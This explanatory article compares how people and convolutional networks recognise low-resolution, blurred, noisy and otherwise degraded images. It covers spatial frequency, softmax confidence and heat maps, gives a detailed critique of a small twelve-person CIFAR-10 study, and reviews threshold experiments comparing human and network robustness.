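# How People and Deep Networks Recognise Low-Resolution and Degraded Images: Strategy, Confidence and Explanation

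## What image degradation removes, and what is being compared

People can often name the object in a picture that is tiny, blurred or noisy. So can deep networks, which are layered programs that learn to recognise images from labelled examples. Researchers in psychology and machine learning compare the two on degraded images, in which lower resolution, blur, noise, lower contrast or a similar change has removed or masked information. Psychologists want to know whether a network is a usable model of human vision, and engineers whether it will fail on images that people can recognise.

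Kabgere (2025), in *Visual Categorization Across Minds and Models*, gave twelve people and a small network the same photograph of an airplane, 32 pixels wide and 32 high. The people rated their confidence in their labels at 4.92 out of 5 on average, and one of them explained the answer "airplane" with the words "Looks like wings". The network also output "airplane", with a value of 0.771, and a heat map of the regions that contributed to that output was strongest along the edges of the wing and body. The example raises three questions about both the people and the network: what in the picture supported the answer, how sure the observer was, and how the observer accounts for the answer.

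The person and the network seem to agree on all three. Whether they do depends on what a 32×32 picture still contains, what 0.771 measures, and whether a phrase can be compared with a heat map.

### What each kind of degradation removes

A 32×32 colour image consists of 3,072 numbers: a red, a green and a blue value for each of 1,024 pixels. A 256×256 image has 64 times as many. An image can also lose its colour. In *80 million tiny images*, Torralba, Fergus and Freeman found that people needed about 64×64 pixels to sort greyscale pictures into 15 kinds of scene, but only 32×32 in colour, which is three to four thousand numbers either way. Cropping can remove an object's surroundings. When Torralba and colleagues cut out some of the smallest objects that people had named correctly within a scene, the objects became unrecognisable. Torralba (2009), in *How many pixels make an image?*, reports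 that people viewing 32×32 colour scenes could name four to five of the objects in them with 80% accuracy, although some of those objects were unrecognisable in isolation. Someone who correctly names an airplane may therefore be relying partly on the sky around it.

Spatial frequency is the other way to describe what an image holds. Any image is a sum of wave patterns made of light and dark stripes, some broad and some fine. Spatial frequency is the number of cycles (one light stripe plus one dark) in a given distance, usually the height of the picture or one degree of visual angle. Low frequencies carry the coarse layout, and high frequencies carry fine detail and sharp edges. A cycle takes up at least two pixels, so a picture 32 pixels high cannot hold frequencies above 16 cycles per picture height, whatever the original contained.

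Lowering the resolution properly means blurring the image first, then discarding pixels. In *Fixations on Low-Resolution Images*, Judd, Durand and Torralba smoothed each colour channel with a small filter, halved the height and width, and repeated the process to produce versions from 512 down to 4 pixels high. On their display, these ranged from 16 cycles per degree to one eighth of a cycle per degree. The smoothing also pulled the colours toward their average, so they stretched the colour range back out to avoid removing colour along with detail.

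Blur alone, or low-pass filtering, removes high frequencies without changing the number of pixels. High-pass filtering keeps the fine edges and removes the coarse structure. People can often recognise faces from the coarse structure. Harmon (1973), in *The Recognition of Faces*, describes an experiment in which people matched 14 smoothly blurred portraits of acquaintances to a list of 28 names, where guessing would give about 3.5%. They got 84% right when each point was the average of a 27×27-point window in a 256×256 picture, and almost 60% with a 51×51 window. The larger window removes the eyes, ears and mouth, so people cannot have relied on them, but it preserves the head shape, hairline and set of the neck and shoulders.

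Pixelation divides an image into squares and gives every pixel in a square the square's average colour. *Defeating Image Obfuscation with Deep Learning* (2016), in an account of how people hide faces and licence plates, notes that a window of n×n pixels cuts the number of distinct pixels by a factor of n². This averaging removes the same fine detail as blur, but it also adds edges between the squares that were not in the scene. The result also depends on where the grid falls, since a block can frame an eye or cut it in half. Harmon found that people identified 48% of portraits made of 16×16 blocks when the grid was placed arbitrarily, and 95% when he chose the best placement for each face.

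In 1973, Leon Harmon and Bela Julesz reported that blurring a pixelated face makes it easier to recognise. Squinting or stepping back also works. Their best-known example was a block portrait of Abraham Lincoln that contained real picture detail only up to 10 cycles per picture height. Everything above that came from the blocks. Filtering out all frequencies above 10 cycles made the face much easier to see. Filtering out only those above 40 cycles, which removes the sharp block edges, helped slightly. Removing only the band from 10 to 40 cycles helped more, even though the highest frequencies remained. They concluded that false detail masks true detail when the two are close in frequency, within about two octaves (a factor of four).

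The effect has held up better than the explanation that high frequencies mask the image. Morrone, Burr and Ross (1983), in *Added noise restores recognizability of coarse quantized images*, made a pixelated face recognisable again by adding high-frequency noise while leaving the block edges at full strength, which masking by high frequencies does not predict. They suggested that the noise stops the viewer from grouping the picture into blocks. Uttal, Baruch and Allen (1995), in *Combining image degradations in a recognition task*, flashed 12 aircraft silhouettes for a tenth of a second each. Blurring after pixelation helped for blocks of 5 and 7 pixels but not for blocks of 3. When random dots were added, blurring mostly made recognition worse. In an earlier experiment where people only had to tell two silhouettes apart, Uttal and colleagues had found no benefit from blurring. The gain therefore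 depends on the task and on how else the image is degraded, and a theory based on frequencies alone probably cannot account for it.

Goffaux's *Book Review* (2016), which discusses Talis Bachmann's book on pixelated images, notes that early studies often used pixelation to vary spatial frequency. Researchers still have to decide whether to pixelate when they enlarge a 32×32 picture for a person to view on a modern screen. Torralba and colleagues used smooth interpolation because pixelation impairs recognition. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) describes a test that enlarges images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32×32 photographs in ten classes, to 256×256 with hard-edged squares to avoid smoothing. Both choices are defensible, but the choice affects comparisons with networks because it changes the picture people see, while a network built for 32×32 input receives the same 3,072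 numbers either way.

Noise adds a random amount to each original pixel value. In *CIFAR10 to Compare Visual Recognition Performance between Deep Neural Networks and Humans* (2018), the noise is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 13 steps on the usual 0–255 scale. Noise obscures fine detail most, because averaging over a 4×4 patch cuts independent noise to a quarter, leaving coarse structure visible when a one-pixel whisker is not. Lowering the contrast moves every value toward middle grey. At 10% contrast, the range from 0 to 1 shrinks to 0.45–0.55. In a digital file, this loses only some precision to rounding, and a program could stretch the values back. But the eye has to detect much smaller differences, and a network receives inputs unlike those it was trained on.

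Test sets often include other kinds of change as well. *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (2026) analyses a collection with twelve families of change and about 83,000 human trials in 16 categories. The collection includes greyscale, contrast, filtering and uniform noise. It also includes phase noise, which shifts an image's component waves relative to one another. This breaks up edges but keeps the amount of each frequency. Another family is rotation, which removes almost no information but makes images hard to recognise for other reasons.

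### How a convolutional network reaches an answer

Kabgere's network is a convolutional network (CNN), which applies the same small filters across the whole image, layer after layer. Each filter in the first layer has a 3×3 grid of weights for each of the three colours, 27 weights in all. The network multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it and adds the products. It then moves the filter by one pixel and repeats the calculation. The results form a grid called a feature map, with high values wherever the patch resembles the filter's pattern, such as a dark-to-light edge or a spot of blue.

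Each layer has many filters, and each filter produces a feature map. The network sets negative values in these maps to zero, and the next layer's filters run over the stack of maps instead of the pixels. Some layers also reduce the resolution of the maps, so that a value deep in the network depends on a large part of the image. At the end, the network averages each remaining map to one number and computes each class's score as a weighted sum of these numbers. Training sets the weights by adjusting them a little at a time in the direction that raises the probability of the correct label.

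The images are only 32×32 pixels even before they are degraded. The standard version of this network, ResNet-18, starts with 7×7 filters that move two pixels at a time and then pools neighbouring values, which would reduce each image to an 8×8 grid of positions before the main layers. Kabgere therefore used 3×3 filters that move one pixel at a time and dropped the pooling step, a common adjustment for small images.

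Scores can be any size, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1. For a class i with score z_i,

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where the sum runs over all classes. Take three classes with invented scores:

| Class | Score | e to the score | Softmax | Softmax with all scores doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| airplane | 3.0 | 20.09 | 0.766 | 0.946 |
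| bird | 1.5 | 4.48 | 0.171 | 0.047 |
| deer | 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.063 | 0.006 |

The largest of these values, 0.766, is the softmax confidence. Doubling the scores leaves the ranking and the label unchanged but raises the confidence to 0.946, so two networks can agree on every label and still differ widely in confidence. Adding the same amount to all three scores does not change the confidence, because softmax depends only on the differences between them. Since the values must add up to 1, even a plain grey square gets a label. People can decline to answer if the experimenter lets them. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* gives them a "Cannot tell" button to separate recognition from lucky guesses.

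### Why equal accuracy does not show equal strategy

A person and a network may both label every airplane correctly, the person by its wings and the network by the blue background. As long as the airplanes appear against blue backgrounds, accuracy won't reveal this difference. Cognitive scientists distinguish performance, the observable behaviour, from competence, which *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) describes as the internal knowledge underlying a capacity. Firestone's *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020) applies the distinction to vision. The distinction also matters when performance differs, because a strange failure may reflect a deep difference between two systems or only a superficial one.

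*Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that outscored people at telling closed outlines from open ones without having learned what "closed" means. The outlines appeared among distracting line fragments. People were right 88% of the time, and a trained ResNet-50, a larger network from the same family as Kabgere's, was right 99.95% of the time. The network's accuracy fell almost to chance when the experimenters changed the width or colour of the lines, whereas people shown white lines instead of black still scored about 91%. A second network, restricted to patches of 33×33 pixels, reached nearly 90% without access to the whole outline. It could use the loose end of a short line, which in these pictures occurred only in open outlines.

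The ResNet-50 still worked on new images in which short distractor lines hid this clue, so it was probably using something else, which Funke and colleagues did not identify. They also acknowledge that its failures do not prove that it lacked the concept. But their experiment does show that a high score alone is not enough to infer a human-like method.

Telling strategies apart takes other kinds of evidence. One is how accuracy changes as degradation increases, since two observers who are equally accurate on clear images may differ at moderate blur. Differences in viewing time complicate this comparison. Uttal and colleagues allowed a tenth of a second per image, Torralba and colleagues set no limit, and an ordinary CNN has no equivalent of viewing time. Another kind of evidence is whether two observers fail on the same images and give the same wrong labels. *Can you hear me now?* (2020) adds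 biases and susceptibility to illusions to the comparisons that go beyond overall accuracy.

Experiments that alter the images or the network give stronger evidence. If removing texture sharply lowers one observer's accuracy but leaves the other's unchanged, the first relied on texture in a way that the second did not. Retraining a network on blurred images tests whether a gap between it and people came from its design or its earlier training, though a network that matches human accuracy after retraining may still use a different strategy. The remaining evidence is confidence and explanations, which observers report themselves or researchers extract from them. These are the hardest kinds of evidence to compare between people and networks, although they seem the most direct.

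### Two mismatches

A rating of 4.92 out of 5 and a softmax value of 0.771 measure different things. The rating is an average over twelve people, who each rated their confidence in their own answer on a five-step scale. People may mean different things by a 4, and the step from 3 to 4 need not equal the step from 4 to 5. Dividing 4.92 by 5 gives 0.98, but this is not a probability. The softmax value comes from one network and is calculated from the differences between ten class scores. With ten classes it cannot fall below 0.1, and training affects it but does not require the network to judge its own answer. So the figures do not show that people were surer than the network. For each observer separately, we can check whether confidence rises and falls with accuracy. Where people state probabilities, we can also check calibration, which is whether the stated probability matches the share of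 correct answers.

The explanations also differ in kind. "Looks like wings" names a part of an object, while Kabgere's Grad-CAM heat map marks places in the image. The heat map is an attribution map, which shows how much each region contributed to the network's output. Many papers call these attention maps, but they are unrelated to the attention mechanism in other kinds of network. An attribution map doesn't show which feature of a region the network responded to. Strong values along a wing could reflect a response to the wing's shape, to the contrast between metal and sky, or to some texture that a person would never mention.

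The person's words have the opposite gap, and they may not be accurate either. In another experiment Harmon describes, people identified colleagues from an artist's sketches. Several viewers of one sketch said that the nose and eyes had been important, while others said that the eyes were badly drawn and had not helped. Harmon also warned that people's success in finding a face from a list of features does not suggest that ordinary recognition works through such a list. "Looks like wings" could be the reason a person answered "airplane", or a sensible description they gave after recognising it.

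## A twelve-person study of labels, confidence and heat maps

The airplane was one of ten photographs that Kabgere showed to the twelve people and the network, collecting a label, a measure of confidence and some form of explanation each time. Kabgere concluded that people recognise such pictures by their shape and by analogy with familiar things, whereas the network relies on local texture. The study gives little evidence for this conclusion, though it may be true of many networks. Its tables contradict its text on points that matter to the conclusion, and its design does not separate shape from texture.

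### Ten pictures, twelve people and one network

Kabgere picked ten photographs from CIFAR-10, two each of airplanes, automobiles, birds, cats and deer, aiming for a range from clear to ambiguous, and used them at their normal size. The participants were classmates and colleagues who filled in an online form. For each picture they chose one of the ten CIFAR-10 class names, rated their confidence and wrote a short reason. They also reported their strategy (shape, texture, colour, familiarity or guessing), the part of the picture they had focused on, and how much mental effort the answer took. In addition, they rated their mood, enjoyment and trust in AI.

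Kabgere trained the network, a ResNet-18, from scratch for five epochs (full passes through the training images). It reached about 70.7% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set. For each of the ten pictures, Kabgere recorded the network's label, its softmax confidence and a Grad-CAM heat map.

Collecting ratings and reasons on the same images that a network classifies is a good idea. In *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) recommend giving people and algorithms matching test items. They also recommend asking participants how hard the task was and what strategies they used, and note that machine-learning papers seldom report this. With such data, researchers can check, image by image, whether a person and a network that agree on the label also have low confidence on the same images and rely on the same parts of them. Kabgere sets out these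 questions clearly and prints enough data for readers to check some of the answers.

### The answers

The network labelled seven of the ten pictures correctly. People's average confidence ranged from 4.42 to 4.92 out of 5. Kabgere prints 14 of the 120 responses that the twelve people gave to the ten pictures, and these come from seven of the participants. The table below combines the network's results with the human averages and the printed labels.

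| Picture | Network's label | Softmax confidence | Mean human confidence | Printed human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| airplane_00 | airplane | 0.771 | 4.92 | airplane, airplane |
| airplane_01 | deer (wrong) | 0.486 | 4.58 | airplane, deer (wrong) |
| automobile_00 | automobile | 0.329 | 4.75 | automobile |
| automobile_01 | automobile | 0.957 | 4.92 | automobile |
| bird_00 | bird | 0.358 | 4.67 | bird |
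| bird_01 | cat (wrong) | 0.531 | 4.42 | cat (wrong) |
| cat_00 | cat | 0.887 | 4.92 | cat |
| cat_01 | cat | 0.755 | 4.83 | cat |
| deer_00 | airplane (wrong) | 0.369 | 4.50 | deer, airplane (wrong) |
| deer_01 | deer | 0.622 | 4.75 | deer, deer |

According to Kabgere, nearly all participants relied mainly on shape and familiarity. Shape appears in 11 of the 14 printed responses and familiarity in 6. Most of the written reasons name a part of the object, such as "Ears and whiskers" or "Wheel outlines visible", but one person explained "airplane" with "Blue sky background".

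Kabgere takes these answers as signs that people matched each picture to remembered examples. The paper also connects them with bounded rationality, Herbert Simon's idea that people with limited time and information settle for a good-enough answer rather than search for the best one. The data do not test either account. A person who selects "familiarity" has not reported making an analogy, and people would also be confident with little effort if most of the pictures were easy.

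Kabgere infers from the heat maps that the network focused on small local features and that texture misled it. Kabgere proposes a hybrid system in which explicit rules check the network's answer, for example by confirming that there are wings before accepting "airplane". But the system would still have to find the wings in a 32×32 picture, which is much of the original problem.

### Three human errors

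Kabgere states that all participants labelled every picture correctly, but three of the 14 printed responses are wrong. Even if the other 106 responses were all correct, accuracy would be 97.5%. A perfect score would also be surprising. Jordan (2024), in *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU*, cites a human accuracy of 94% that Andrej Karpathy reported in 2011, and at that rate 120 answers would include about seven errors.

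All three wrong labels match the network's wrong label for the same picture. The chance of this would be 1 in 729 if people picked at random among the nine wrong classes, but people do not pick at random, and a blurry bird can look more like a cat than a truck. It is harder to explain why one person mistook an airplane for a deer and another mistook a deer for an airplane, just as the network did. These pictures may contain misleading evidence that affected both people and the network. Or participants may have seen the network's answers. They rated their trust in AI for each picture, but it is unclear from the description of the procedure whether the form showed the network's labels.

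If the pictures were misleading, the errors count against Kabgere's conclusion, since people and the network would be failing in the same way. Two of the three people who answered wrongly listed texture as a strategy, and one wrote "Fur texture seems like cat". The third only guessed. All 11 correct responses mention shape, and none of the wrong ones do. Shape is therefore associated with success in the printed responses, but some people also used the cue that Kabgere attributes to the network. Texture may not have caused their mistakes, because someone who cannot make out a shape has to rely on something else.

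The confidence summary does not fit the printed responses either. It gives 3 as the lowest rating for deer_00, yet the person who guessed "airplane" rated their confidence at 2. The standard deviation for that picture is 0.53, but if one of the twelve ratings were a 2, it would be at least 0.87 with the same average. The other five pictures with a stated minimum of 3 have standard deviations too small for even one rating of 3. Kabgere may have calculated the summary from a different version of the data. Readers cannot check this from the paper, because the full responses are available only on request.

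### Two accounts of one heat map

The claim about texture depends on the heat maps. Kabgere shows three of the ten, for airplane_00, deer_00 and bird_00, and refers readers to Appendix A for the full set. That appendix contains only a link to a research-ethics training certificate.

The deer_00 map is the most important of the three because it accompanies an error. Kabgere first says the map highlights diagonal shapes near the top of the picture, which the network mistook for parts of an airplane, but later says it highlights patches of fur-like texture. If the network mistook a diagonal edge for a wing, it was using shape, even if incorrectly. Only the second description supports the conclusion about texture, though fur-like texture would be odd evidence for an airplane.

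Kabgere then contrasts this map with people's attention to antlers at the top of the picture. But in the two printed responses for deer_00, the focus is "bottom" in one and "center" in the other. "Top" does appear in a response to the other deer.

The discussion of bird_01 similarly mixes up answers to two different pictures. Kabgere contrasts people, who found a "beak-like outline" in this picture, with the network, whose heat map was diffuse and whose confidence was only 0.36. But 0.36 is the network's confidence for bird_00, which it labelled correctly. It labelled bird_01 a cat, with a confidence of 0.531. In the printed responses, the remark about the beak is also for bird_00, and the only reason given for bird_01 is the one about cat fur.

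Some of these are probably copying mistakes, but a wrong file name matters more here than it would in a larger study because each picture is a tenth of the data. Much of the argument that people and the network work differently also depends on the perfect human score and the fur-like texture.

### A network with too little training

The 70.7% is far below what this network can reach, although Kabgere describes it as in line with benchmarks for lightweight networks. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained a ResNet-18 with the same changes for small images, initial learning rate, and random crops and flips, but for 40 epochs. It reached 92.92% on the CIFAR-10 test set in a single run. *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (2026) reports about 93% for a ResNet-18 after 100 epochs, and *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026)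 trains the same adapted design for 200 epochs. Pretraining on other images raises accuracy further. In *Vision Transformer Finetuning Benefits from Non-Smooth Components* (2026), pretrained vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and exchange information between all of them, reach about 99% after further training on CIFAR-10.

The network's size does not explain the gap. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, while Jordan's network has fewer than 2 million and reaches 94% in 9.9 epochs with a carefully tuned training recipe. The 94% is measured by averaging the network's outputs over several shifted and mirrored copies of each test image. Without the copies, it reaches 93.2%. *Muon Is Theoretically Wrong For Convolutions, But Empirically Effective* (2026) uses a version of the recipe that aims for 94% in eight epochs. According to Jordan, the best result on CIFAR-10 in 2011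 was 80.5%.

Kabgere's network therefore gets about 29% of test images wrong, roughly four times as many as Gogulapati's. The two networks may also make different kinds of errors. In Gogulapati's results, the most common confusions are dogs labelled as cats (67 images) and cats labelled as dogs (66), followed by cat as bird, bird as deer and cat as deer. Confusions between airplanes and deer, which make up two of Kabgere's three errors, are not among these five. They could well disappear with more training, in which case explaining them would show what this network had not yet learned rather than why CNNs in general confuse deer with airplanes.

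The study also cannot show how low resolution affects recognition, because all ten pictures have the same resolution and there are no larger versions for comparison. People rarely see 32×32 pictures, but they are the only kind of input this network has ever had. Kabgere says the network is less reliable on "ambiguous or low-resolution inputs", but low resolution cannot explain why it failed on three of these pictures and succeeded on seven.

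### Why the cues remain unknown

Ten pictures are too few to estimate either observer's accuracy well. If they were a random sample, seven correct answers would give a 95% confidence interval of about 35% to 93%. But Kabgere chose the pictures by judgement, and they leave out half of the CIFAR-10 classes, including dogs, which a network easily confuses with cats.

A larger sample would still not settle the main question, because Kabgere did not remove or alter any cue for either the people or the network. Funke and colleagues note that networks can reach high accuracy on ordinary photographs using either shape or texture, so the seven correct labels do not show which this network used.

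We also do not know how the participants saw the pictures. Cowley and colleagues warn that screen size and browser resolution can affect results in online studies, especially with small or blurry images. Kabgere gives no display size, viewing distance or time limit. By contrast, *LAION-C* (2025), which introduces a test set of distorted images, tested 19 students in a dark room and screened their eyesight. The students saw each image at a fixed distance for 2.5 seconds, then had 2 seconds to answer. Such control matters less when studying people's reasons than when measuring their accuracy. But a participant who can enlarge a picture, step back from it or study it for a minute has a different task from one who sees it briefly.

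The last difficulty is that Kabgere interpreted the heat maps by eye. Funke and colleagues caution against reading human-like processes into other systems, citing Braitenberg vehicles, imaginary machines with very simple rules whose movements look to people like fear or aggression. Heat maps can lead to the same mistake, because someone who knows that the network answered "airplane" may see a wing in any diagonal streak. It would help to have several people describe the maps without knowing the network's answers, and to measure how much each map overlaps with the regions that participants mark. Kabgere recorded people's focus only as "center", "edges", "top" or "bottom". The maps may not be much more precise, since Grad-CAM usually uses the last convolutional layer, which in this network has only a 4×4 grid of positions.

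## How fast accuracy falls for people and for networks

Kabgere tested only one resolution. In a threshold experiment, the experimenter degrades pictures to several levels, from clear to almost unrecognisable, and finds the level at which each observer reaches a fixed accuracy, such as 80%. In early comparisons of this kind, people tolerated much more noise and blur than CNNs. The best models have since caught up on blur and several other kinds of degradation.

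### How to find a threshold

The levels of degradation have to range from easy to impossible. Most observers are nearly perfect on clear pictures, and everyone guesses on the worst ones, so differences appear mainly in between. A test set described in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) uses eight levels of image contrast: 100, 50, 30, 15, 10, 5, 3 and 1%.

The experimenter then fits a psychometric curve, an S-shaped function that relates accuracy to the strength of the signal. A common choice is the Weibull function,

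$$P(x) = g + (1-g)\left(1 - e^{-(x/a)^b}\right)$$

where x is the signal strength (the contrast, for example) and g is the accuracy that guessing alone would give. The value of a sets where the curve rises, and b sets how steeply. The threshold is the x at which the curve crosses the chosen accuracy.

The share of pictures an observer must recognise to score 80% depends on the number of possible answers. With two answers, an observer can reach 80% by recognising 60% of the pictures and guessing the rest. With 16 answers, guesses are right less often, so the observer must recognise about 79%. Thresholds are therefore comparable only between observers who did the same task.

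Each person should see each test picture only once, because someone who has seen a clear version may remember it when the blurred one appears. A network doesn't remember earlier test pictures, so it can be tested on every version. De Cesarei, Cavicchi and colleagues (2021), in *Do Humans and Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Use Visual Information Similarly*, tested networks at 15 levels of each degradation but people at only four, so they know less precisely how human accuracy falls.

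### Why viewing time matters

People need very little time to understand a clear photograph. According to *The Briefest of Glances* (2012), they reached 75% accuracy on several scene-classification tasks when the picture was visible for 19 to 67 milliseconds, and did no better beyond about 100 milliseconds. But the visual system can keep processing a picture after it has disappeared. To limit this, experimenters immediately replace the picture with a mask, usually a patch of noise.

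Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues (2017), in *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*, showed people a fixation square for 300 milliseconds, a picture for 200, and a high-contrast noise mask for another 200. Participants then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 categories. The networks passed information only forward, from pixels to answer, whereas the brain also has many feedback connections. The short display and the mask were meant to reduce the influence of that feedback, though they cannot remove it entirely.

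Brief viewing times make sense for comparing a CNN with the first rapid stage of human vision. They are less fair for deciding whether a network could replace a person who checks blurry photographs, because that person would normally look for as long as necessary. If people outperform a network after seeing an image for 200 milliseconds, more time would probably only widen their lead. If a network outperforms people who had several seconds, lack of time is unlikely to be the reason.

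### How few pixels people need

Torralba's experiments tested how well people recognise tiny images without time pressure. Searston (2019) reports 81.8% accuracy in Torralba's scene task for 32×32-pixel colour pictures. In the related experiment by Torralba and colleagues, six people sorted 585 colour pictures into 15 kinds of scene at sizes from 8×8 to 256×256. They performed only 7% worse at 32×32 than at 256×256, but their performance fell quickly at smaller sizes. Nobody could have scored 100%, because some categories overlap.

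People needed larger pictures when the colour was removed, but colour matters much less when a picture has plenty of detail. In the 2017 experiment by Geirhos and colleagues, three people saw ordinary photographs in colour and in greyscale. Removing the colour lowered their accuracy by 1.88 percentage points on average, which was not statistically significant. Colour may help more in tiny pictures because it separates regions whose outlines have disappeared, such as a strip of sand and a strip of sea.

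People also do well at finding objects in small pictures. Torralba and colleagues shrank photographs until the shorter side was 32 pixels, then asked four people whether each one contained a car. The participants missed about 10% of the cars but still did better than the best algorithms from a 2006 competition, which were given the full-resolution photographs.

Much of this ability depends on the rest of the scene. xcorr's *how many pixels make an object like 30* (2011), a blog post about Torralba's paper, gives the example of an observer who correctly named a sink that covered only about 8×4 pixels. A bathroom makes a sink likely, but nobody had told the observer that the picture showed a bathroom. The observer had to work out the room and its objects together, although the objects were unrecognisable on their own. Parikh, Zitnick and Chen (2011) argue that people need such context to recognise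 objects at low resolution but not at high resolution, where the object's own appearance is enough. The number of pixels a person needs therefore depends on whether those pixels show the object alone or a whole scene.

### The human lead in early tests

In 2017, Geirhos and colleagues compared people with AlexNet, GoogLeNet and VGG-16, three CNNs published between 2012 and 2015 and trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The 39,680 human trials came from only three people in the colour experiment and five in each of the others. One author took part in all but one of the experiments. The differences under noise were still too large for these limitations to matter much. In the table, a noise width of 0.1 means that each pixel became lighter or darker by a random amount, up to a tenth of the range from black to white.

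| Observer | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy at noise width 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| VGG-16 | 89.9% | 44.0% |
| GoogLeNet | 81.7% | 34.0% |
| AlexNet | 70.0% | 19.3% |

VGG-16 was nine percentage points more accurate than people on images without noise, but 31 points less accurate on images with it. Low contrast separated people from networks less clearly than noise did. AlexNet and GoogLeNet lost accuracy faster than people as contrast fell, but VGG-16 did not. At 1% contrast, VGG-16 was still correct 17.5% of the time, while people and the other two networks were at the chance level of 6.25%.

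In 2018, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues extended the work to twelve kinds of degradation and 82,880 human trials in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*. Three people took part in the colour experiment and five or six in each of the others, and the viewing conditions were the same. The networks were GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and the deeper ResNet-152. ImageNet has 1,000 narrow classes, including over a hundred breeds of dog, while people naturally say "dog". The experimenters therefore added up the softmax values of all the classes in each of the 16 broad categories, and took the category with the highest total as the network's answer.

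Networks not trained on the degradations were about as accurate as people after minor colour changes. People had a small lead at low contrast, under phase noise, and when the experimenters equalised how much of each spatial frequency the images contained. Their lead was larger for uniform noise, blur, high-pass filtering, rotation and three versions of the eidolon distortion, which imitates how objects look at the edge of vision. The same paper reports that networks trained on a particular degradation could beat people on it.

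Dodge and Karam (2017), in *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance*, gave people unlimited time and a harder task, telling ten breeds of dog apart. The 15 participants, recruited online, could see example photographs of each breed throughout. They averaged 92.9% on clear pictures, excluding one participant who scored 8%. The degraded pictures had either blur with a standard deviation of 2 to 10 pixels or noise with a standard deviation of 40 to 200. People were more accurate than VGG16, a version of Google's Inception network and ResNet-50 on both blur and noise, even after the networks had trained on blurred or noisy pictures. Blur reduced people's accuracy more than noise did, and the reverse was true of the networks.

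The test procedure makes these curves harder to interpret. Each picture first appeared at its most degraded level and returned in a milder version only if the answer was wrong. A correct answer counted for all milder levels too. Someone guessing at random among ten breeds would have had five chances by the mildest degraded level and would score about 41% there instead of 10%. Dodge and Karam tested the networks the same way, so people and networks both had these extra chances. But an attentive person could notice that pictures returned only after mistakes and rule out the earlier answer, which a network could not do. This might have slightly widened the human lead, though people would probably have led without it.

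A second experiment suggests that unlimited time was not the main reason either. In *Can the early human visual system compete with Deep Neural Networks?*, Dodge and Karam tested eight people in a laboratory, showing each picture for 100 milliseconds. The eight classes were easy to tell apart, and people scored 99.3% on clear pictures. On degraded pictures, they were far more accurate than networks trained only on clear ones. Networks trained on the same degradations came close to people at most levels of degradation but were less accurate at the strongest. A fixation cross followed each picture instead of a noise mask, so people may have kept processing the image after it disappeared.

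The pattern also held for whole scenes. In *Assessing Neural Network Scene Classification from Degraded Images*, Tadros, Cullen and colleagues (2019) gave 207 people unlimited time to judge whether 200 scenes were indoors or outdoors. They made 35 versions of each scene, including blurred, noisy and scrambled ones. An AlexNet trained on scenes rivalled people on the intact pictures but lost more accuracy than they did on the degraded ones. It still stayed well above chance over a wide range of degradation, though the task had only two possible answers.

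### Thresholds for coarse structure, fine detail and phase

De Cesarei and colleagues measured the gap by having fourteen people and four CNNs decide whether each of 576 colour photographs showed an animal or a vehicle. The people saw each photograph for 800 milliseconds. The CNNs had been pretrained on ImageNet, then trained further on 3,130 undegraded pictures of animals and vehicles. The researchers degraded the photographs with low-pass filtering, high-pass filtering and phase scrambling, a form of phase noise. They then stretched each degraded picture to the full brightness range so that faintness would not put people at a disadvantage. The table gives the thresholds for 80% accuracy.

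| Observer | Low-pass threshold | High-pass threshold | Phase-scrambling threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.43 | 6.02 | 58.4% |
| DenseNet-201 | 4.14 | 3.73 | 43.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 4.33 | 3.49 | 41.9% |
| VGG-16 | 4.38 | 3.83 | 37.0% |
| AlexNet | 5.12 | 3.45 | 33.7% |

People did better than the networks in every column, although their threshold is the lowest in the first and the highest in the other two. A low-pass filter removes frequencies above its cutoff, so a lower threshold means the observer needs less detail. A high-pass filter removes frequencies below its cutoff, so a higher threshold means the observer needs less coarse structure. For phase scrambling, the threshold is the percentage of random phase, so a higher one means greater tolerance.

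The filter thresholds appear to be base-2 logarithms of cycles per image, since only that scale puts the human values within the range of cutoffs that people saw. On that reading, with low-pass filtering, people reached 80% accuracy with frequencies up to about 11 cycles per image. DenseNet-201, ResNet-50 and VGG-16 needed 18 to 21, and AlexNet needed 35. The gap was much larger for high-pass filtering. People could lose everything below about 65 cycles and still reach 80%, while the networks needed frequencies from about 11 to 14 cycles upwards. The filters begin to weaken frequencies well before the cutoff, over a range of three octaves (a factor of eight).

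De Cesarei and colleagues suspected that the networks struggled with fine detail because of their input, rather than because successive layers of convolution blurred the detail away. Low frequencies are much stronger than high ones in ordinary photographs, and the early stages of human vision seem to even out this difference. To imitate this, the researchers whitened the pictures, boosting the higher frequencies until the spectrum was roughly flat, and repeated the networks' further training and testing on them. The high-pass thresholds of the three newer networks rose to between 5.17 and 5.25, or about 36 to 38 cycles per image, which closed much of the gap. Their low-pass thresholds got worse, at 24 to 34 cycles, and their results with phase scrambling hardly changed. Much of the weakness with fine detail therefore came from the balance of frequencies in the input, and the same networks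 could overcome it.

People's lead over networks with phase-scrambled images was larger than in the 2018 study by Geirhos and colleagues, which found only a small lead under phase noise. People saw each image for 800 milliseconds, compared with 200 milliseconds followed by a mask in the 2018 study. The longer viewing time could explain the larger lead, but the tasks, networks and scrambling method also differed.

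### Large models since 2025

None of these results describes the best current systems. In 2025, *LAION-C* compared people with a range of vision models on distorted pictures. The best models matched or slightly exceeded people on the Mosaic and Glitched distortions, although people still beat most of the other models. Models were usually more accurate than people on distortions that covered parts of the object or altered its brightness. People beat every model on the strongest version of the Vertical Lines distortion.

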